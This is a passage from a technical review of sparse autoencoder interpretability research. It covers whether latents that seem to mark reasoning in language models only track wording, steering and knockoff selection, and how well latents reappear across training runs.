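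The gains are uncertain. The largest gain on AIME is four more problems out of 30. Galichin and colleagues first tested all 46 latents on MATH-500 and continued mainly with the best performers, so the later MATH-500 gains partly reflect this selection. They compared the steered model with an unsteered one, and steering random latents would have been a useful second control. Ma and colleagues add that a latent for "wait" could improve results simply by making the model write "wait", because the model normally checks its work after writing that word.

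### Latents that appear with reasoning training

Galichin and colleagues' second argument is harder to explain by wording alone. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, the model the DeepSeek version was made from, and then trained the SAE further with different combinations of model and text. They counted a latent as present if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original.

None of the 46 latents appeared in the SAE for the base model on ordinary text. Changing only the model, to the reasoning model, still produced none, and changing only the text, to chains of thought, produced just 4%. Changing both produced 51% to 60%, depending on which changed first. If the latents detected only wording, more of them should have appeared when only the text changed.

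This suggests that the latents depend on something the model learned in reasoning training, but it could still have been wording. A reasoning model has learned when to write "wait", and a latent that activates when the model is about to write it would appear only in that model. Galichin and colleagues also point out that their matching rule would miss a latent whose direction rotated during training.

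Ma and colleagues did not test these 46 latents as a group, because they chose their candidates by Cohen's d. In the same SAE, none of the 40 context-dependent latents they examined passed the counterexample search. Gemini's confidence was high for 33 of those verdicts, a lower proportion than for the Gemma 3 models.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Latents that respond to reasoning may not be the ones that influence it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, therefore chose latents by their effect on what the model writes. They studied five reasoning strategies, including backtracking and checking an answer by another method. For each strategy, they found latents whose atoms promote its typical words, then tested which of these latents made the model use the strategy more. Between 52% and 61% did so, compared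 with 27% to 33% of latents selected by the score of Galichin and colleagues.

Three language models judged whether the next 512 tokens showed the strategy more clearly than unsteered text did. Steering with the best latents succeeded in 76% of cases on AIME problems and 87% on GPQA, compared with 41% and 49% for directly raising the probability of the strategy's keywords. In one example, the keyword method made the model write "another" but keep testing values as before, whereas steering led it to try a different approach.

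Fang and colleagues conclude that the latents encode strategies rather than just promoting keywords. Their main experiments, in which they steered the last layer, do not fully support this. After that layer, the model only converts the activation into probabilities for the next token, so steering there can affect later reasoning only through the words the model writes. Steering with the latents may have worked better than using the keywords because it changed the probabilities of many more words. In Qwen3-8B, steering also worked from middle layers, where it could have affected the model's internal processing as well.

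The judges also measured strategies by how they appeared in the text. Their prompt suggested counting how often a strategy occurred before and after steering, so a model might have scored well by announcing a new approach without using it. The judges agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, but the annotators were judging the same text.

Accuracy is a better test of whether the reasoning itself changed. Fang and colleagues took wrong answers, inserted "wait" to make the model continue, and used a latent to steer what it wrote next. This corrected about 7 percentage points more of the answers than "wait" alone, though part of the gain may come from a separate trained model that picked the latent for each problem. In a small test, they instead subtracted a latent that marks checking an answer by another method. Such checks fell from 13 to 9 per response, and accuracy on AIME fell from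 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein measured the effect on the answer more directly. They took latent values from runs in which a Pythia model solved school mathematics problems with a chain of thought, and inserted a small set of them into runs without a chain of thought. This raised the log-probability of the answer. That result is better evidence that the latents follow reasoning than a change in style would be, but it doesn't show that any single latent in the set represents reasoning.

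### Looking at more than one token

An ordinary SAE reconstructs activations one token at a time, but a step of reasoning usually spans many tokens. The failures that Ma and colleagues found could therefore come from analyzing single tokens as well as from sparsity. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes SAEs that work on chunks of text instead.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) compared token-level SAEs with an SAE trained on whole reasoning steps, using their latents to predict properties of each step, such as whether it is correct. The token-level latents mostly did no better than simple statistical guesses, and the step-level latents did better. One of the token-level methods used only the latents at the last token of each step, so it may have missed information at earlier tokens.

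### Similar tests on refusal

The same difficulty arises when researchers look for latents behind a model's refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks latents by how much more often they fire when a model refuses a harmful request than when it answers a harmless one. These cases differ in both the request and the response, so a latent for dangerous subjects could also score highly. To reduce this risk, the study reads the activation just before the model responds, then changes the latents to see whether they affect refusal.

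*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a closer parallel to the "wait" problem. It examined a direction in the activations that separates refusals from wrong answers. This direction matched a group of latents for the style of a refusal, but only one of them, which writes the refusal's opening token, had the causal effect. For wrong answers, a search of all 32,768 latents found only cues of topic, phrasing and format. A latent can control a behaviour and still represent wording, since a model that has written the opening of a refusal will usually go on to refuse.

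### Guarding against chance

Among thousands of latents, some will appear to mark any given behaviour by chance. Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents. The copies correlate with one another as the originals do, but add no information about the label beyond what the originals provide. A classifier learns to predict the label from originals and copies together. Each latent's score W is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight.

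If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it and its copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are accidental. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%, the method selects latents with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

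Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents at t = 0.158, so at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower. The paper treats the other 383 as noise, but a latent can miss the threshold because its effect is weak or because other latents carry the same information. The 10% limit is also only approximate here because it relies on Gaussian copies, whereas SAE latents are often exactly zero and never negative.

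Ma and colleagues had already corrected their significance tests for the number of latents, so chance associations were probably not their main problem. Knockoffs could have removed candidates that duplicated others, but they would not have distinguished latents that follow reasoning from latents that follow its wording. A latent for "wait" would usually pass the knockoff filter, because it really is associated with reasoning text.

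## Whether the latents that reappear across training runs are the ones that matter

Ma and colleagues searched for reasoning latents in dictionaries from single training runs. Another run might have given them different candidates, because an SAE's latents depend partly on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained to reconstruct the output of a feedforward block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents.

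### How much two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose compare two dictionaries by pairing their latents one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the atoms. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no partner in any of the other eight. This fraction fell slowly with each added run, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

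Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where the latent fired with 86.5% accuracy. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A single run therefore probably misses properties that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the network's features.

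Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They want researchers to routinely report consistency across runs, since nobody can replicate a finding about a latent that disappears when the SAE is retrained. They measure consistency as the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms after the best one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored 0.80. Latents with more similar atoms also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

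The score of 0.80 and the overlap of 42% differ less than they seem to, because the score is an average that gives partial credit for weak matches, whereas Paulo and Belrose count only strong ones. Song and colleagues also used narrower dictionaries and reported the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as a dictionary gets wider or activates more latents, and rises with longer training.

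Song and colleagues found a TopK SAE more consistent than a ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, even at equal sparsity. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the penalised SAE had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered its average consistency.

Agreement between runs is an imperfect guide to whether the atoms are correct. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with twice as many latents as there were true features in their synthetic data. The learned atoms had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true ones but only 0.77 with those of another run, because several slightly different atoms could represent the same feature. Song and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. Wang and colleagues' synthetic test is a counterexample, since ordinary TopK SAEs scored 0.57 against one another but only 0.48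 against the true atoms.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, which show how often each latent reappears. Each SAE reconstructed layer 7 using 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. Two latents again matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, but here the comparison used only their atoms.

The distribution had two peaks. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and up to a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. The rest, roughly two in five, fell in between. From here on, "reproducible" and "non-reproducible" refer to the first two groups.

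Whether latents reappear across training runs depends on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights and trained SAEs on its activations, almost no latents reappeared. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, so a high score doesn't show that a latent would reappear if the SAE were retrained.

The share of non-reproducible latents fell early in SAE training and then settled at about 8%, even when training continued to 10 billion tokens. It also varied by layer, from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10.

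The type of SAE made a large difference. The table shows results for layer 7, all with 16,384 latents.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Non-reproducible | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
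| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

These figures support Paulo and Belrose's finding about ReLU and TopK, though the ReLU SAEs reconstructed less of the variance. The JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explained as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80 and had a third as many non-reproducible latents, so good reconstruction doesn't require a large number of them.

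### What happens when latents are removed

On average, reproducible latents fired on 0.44% of token positions and non-reproducible ones on 0.18%. Removing equal numbers from each group would remove more activity from the reproducible group and exaggerate its importance. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore removed four non-reproducible latents for every reproducible one, picking them at random and repeating each test ten times.

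By those averages, 100 reproducible latents produce 0.44 activations per token and 400 non-reproducible ones produce 0.72. The protocol therefore removes more activations from the non-reproducible group, which partly compensates for reproducible latents reaching very high values more often.

After removing latents, the researchers measured how much variance the remaining ones explained. They also put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Because removing latents usually shortens the reconstruction, they repeated both tests after rescaling it to its original length. Removing even large numbers of non-reproducible latents did little harm, much less than removing far fewer reproducible ones.

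They then built a dictionary by pooling the atoms of several SAEs, dropping near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often, and training the result briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary made from the atoms that reappeared least often did worse than a new SAE given the same brief training from random weights. But the brief training moved some of the atoms in the first dictionary towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that such directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

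These results are averages over random groups, and they do not always hold for the few most influential latents. They did not hold for those latents in the TopK SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on models with strong massive activations. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem, but in ReLU SAEs with a penalty, 95% to 100% of the 50 most influential latents reappeared.

### The same subspace with different axes

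The atoms of non-reproducible latents are concentrated in a large subspace rather than scattered at random. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions a set of vectors fills, with weakly used dimensions counting for less. In samples of equal size, the non-reproducible atoms filled 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59% to 65%), while the reproducible ones filled about 620 (about 80%).

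Two tests support the earlier finding that this subspace recurs. The main directions of one run's non-reproducible atoms described another run's non-reproducible atoms nearly as well as they described the first run's. A linear classifier trained to recognise non-reproducible atoms in one dictionary worked almost as well on another, with an F1 of around 0.7.

This can happen when activations vary within a plane, equally in every direction. One dictionary might have the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another the same pair turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If latents can be negative, the first dictionary codes the point (1, 0.4) as 1 and 0.4, and the second codes it as 0.99 and −0.42. Both reconstruct it exactly. The second code has a larger penalty for this point, and the first has a larger penalty for some others, but their average penalties over the whole plane are equal.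 The data therefore determine the plane but not the axes, which depend on the run's random seed.

In a plane, the 0.7 rule would still count these atoms as matches, since the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707. With three dimensions it can fail for every atom. The directions (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) are perpendicular to one another and span the same space as the three coordinate axes, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any axis. All three latents would count as new, although the subspace is the same. (These examples are not from the paper.)

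Wang and colleagues explain that a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity, finds the subspace with the most variance when it has fewer latents than dimensions, but any invertible mixture of its atoms does exactly as well. Sparsity usually removes this freedom, because most mixtures need more active latents. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the only exact symmetries of an SAE are reordering and rescaling its latents, but that some approximate freedom can remain within a group of latents that fire together.

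Giving the latents a fixed order removes the freedom completely in the linear case. Wang and colleagues tried the same approach with sparse dictionaries of 4,096 latents for Gemma-2-2B. At least the first thousand latents were more consistent across runs than those of a nested Matryoshka SAE, but average consistency over the whole dictionary was lower.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested their explanation on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent and the identifiability conditions fail. Each input was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotating the axes within the plane could hardly produce a rate that low, because the 0.7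 rule is so lenient in two dimensions, so some learned atoms probably also tilted out of the plane.

The activations still contained evidence of the 20 separate features. The researchers took inputs on which only one non-reproducible latent was active, added that latent's contribution back to the residual, and clustered the results. The cluster centres matched the true directions much better than the learned atoms had, partly because the researchers knew how many features to look for. They present the synthetic model as one way non-reproducible latents can arise, and do not claim that every such latent in a language model arises this way.

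### Predicting reappearance from one run

Training 96 SAEs to find out which latents to trust is impractical for most researchers. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear. For each of three values of K, they trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents each on Pythia-70M. They labelled a latent reproducible if it had a match in both of the other runs by the same 0.7 rule, and non-reproducible if it had a match in neither. They left out latents that had a match in only one.

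They used six statistics:

- the latent's firing frequency
- its average value when active
- the rise in reconstruction error when it is removed
- the length of its encoder direction
- its encoder bias
- crowding, the average cosine similarity between its atom and the ten nearest atoms in the same dictionary

At K = 64, a logistic regression on all six statistics reached an AUC of 0.869. Crowding alone reached 0.816, the best result for any single statistic, while firing frequency alone reached only 0.610. Leaving frequency out of the full set made no difference. Without retraining, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 on the larger Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M. It reached 0.772 on GPT-2, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model.

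The weak result for frequency is surprising because Song and colleagues found that the average similarity between paired atoms in their SAEs rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. But only 160 of about 16,000 latents were in those two groups, and the averages for the other groups ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. Paulo and Belrose found that the relationship can even reverse. The rarest latents tended to have no partner in any other run, but a good number of the latents without partners fired more often than those that every run shared.

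Latents with close neighbours reappeared across training runs more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since an SAE could divide a crowded region among latents in many ways, as with the curved features that Bhalla and colleagues studied, while an isolated direction can seemingly be represented in fewer ways.

An atom in a crowded region could have a match just because more atoms are nearby. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary, which kept its crowded regions but destroyed any real correspondence. No atom then had a match above 0.7, so they labelled the most similar pairs as matches, in the same proportion as in the real data. Crowding predicted these false matches no better than chance (AUC 0.501).

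An atom could also match a close neighbour of its true counterpart, and cosine similarity alone cannot rule this out. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical atoms and never fire together, or perpendicular atoms and always fire together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. Lim and colleagues therefore compared when the latents fired. The activity of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a latent and its second-best match. The correlation between matched latents was highest in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, at 0.95, and was 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

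Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts, which get several latents in every run, while isolated latents may be left over from the random starting weights. This and the finding that non-reproducible atoms share a smaller subspace could both be true, because a subspace of 450 dimensions has room for thousands of nearly perpendicular atoms, so atoms can share it without being close neighbours. Neither study measured both properties in the same dictionaries.

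About 64% of latents were reproducible at K = 64 and 56% at K = 128, but only 3.4% at K = 256. At K = 256, 69% of the latents were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were reproducible. Adjusting the 0.7 threshold for the similarity expected by chance did not eliminate the drop. Lim and colleagues don't identify the cause, but it may be that sparsity hardly constrains the atoms when each 512-dimensional activation has 256 active latents.

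### How much data reproducible latents need

A dictionary can learn to reconstruct activations long before its latents stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the percentage of latents that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

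| Model and SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Reconstruction improved far less with more data. A standard score measures how much of the language model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, with 1 meaning all of it. The BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million activations scored on average only 0.007 below the reference, although hardly any of their latents matched. More data also did not consistently improve how well single latents detected known concepts.

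Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the activations will converge to the same latents as one trained on all of them. The proof assumes that training reaches the best solution and that this solution is unique. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data will not determine which one a training run finds. This fits the plateau that Gerasimov and colleagues found after 10 billion tokens.

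The reference is only another trained SAE, so the percentages do not show how many latents are correct. They may also be too high, because the two SAEs probably started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of paired latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance among thousands of latents.

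The studies that varied the seed have a similar weakness. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes latents easier to match, so fewer latents might reappear if the order changed too.

### Word fragments, phrases and shared directions

Non-reproducible latents respond more often than reproducible ones to how words are spelled. In Gerasimov and colleagues' automatic descriptions of the GPT-2 latents, the word "substring" appeared for 38.9% of non-reproducible latents and 11.3% of reproducible ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical non-reproducible latent fired on words beginning with "Tor", while a typical reproducible one fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents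 into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

This is probably compatible with the reasoning experiments, in which latents that appeared to mark reasoning often followed its wording. If dictionaries favour surface cues, latents for those cues should reappear, but the two studies looked at different kinds of surface cue. The non-reproducible latents in GPT-2 often respond to fragments of words, whereas the reasoning latents responded to whole words and phrases, such as "First, I need to". Descriptions of the reasoning latents would probably mention a phrase, as descriptions of reproducible latents typically do.

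Even latents for word fragments usually reappear, because the reproducible group is so much larger. The percentages above come from 1,020 non-reproducible and 6,547 reproducible latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, so about 400 non-reproducible latents and 740 reproducible ones have "substring" in their description. A latent can therefore be both superficial and reproducible. Ma and colleagues did not retrain their SAEs, so we don't know how many of their candidates would reappear.

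Reproducible latents also differ from shared directions, though the two are easy to confuse. Whether a category has a shared direction depends on the network's activations, whereas whether a latent is reproducible also depends on the SAE and its training. The labrador offset is absent from most mentions of dogs, so it is not a shared direction of that category, but every run might still learn an atom for it. Conversely, massive activations have a single dominant direction, but TopK SAEs can reconstruct it from different atoms in each run.

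The model of Ma and colleagues suggests a connection between whether a latent reappears and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. A category's shared direction is a single line, so every run should tend to place an atom along it. The Gaussian variation has no preferred axes, so the latents that represent it should differ between runs while spanning the same subspace. They should also contribute little to the reconstruction, because the penalty suppresses most of the variation. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. But in their synthetic data, 20 distinct features in a plane also produced latents that rarely reappeared, even though the subspace they spanned did. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the variation in GPT-2 is diffuse.
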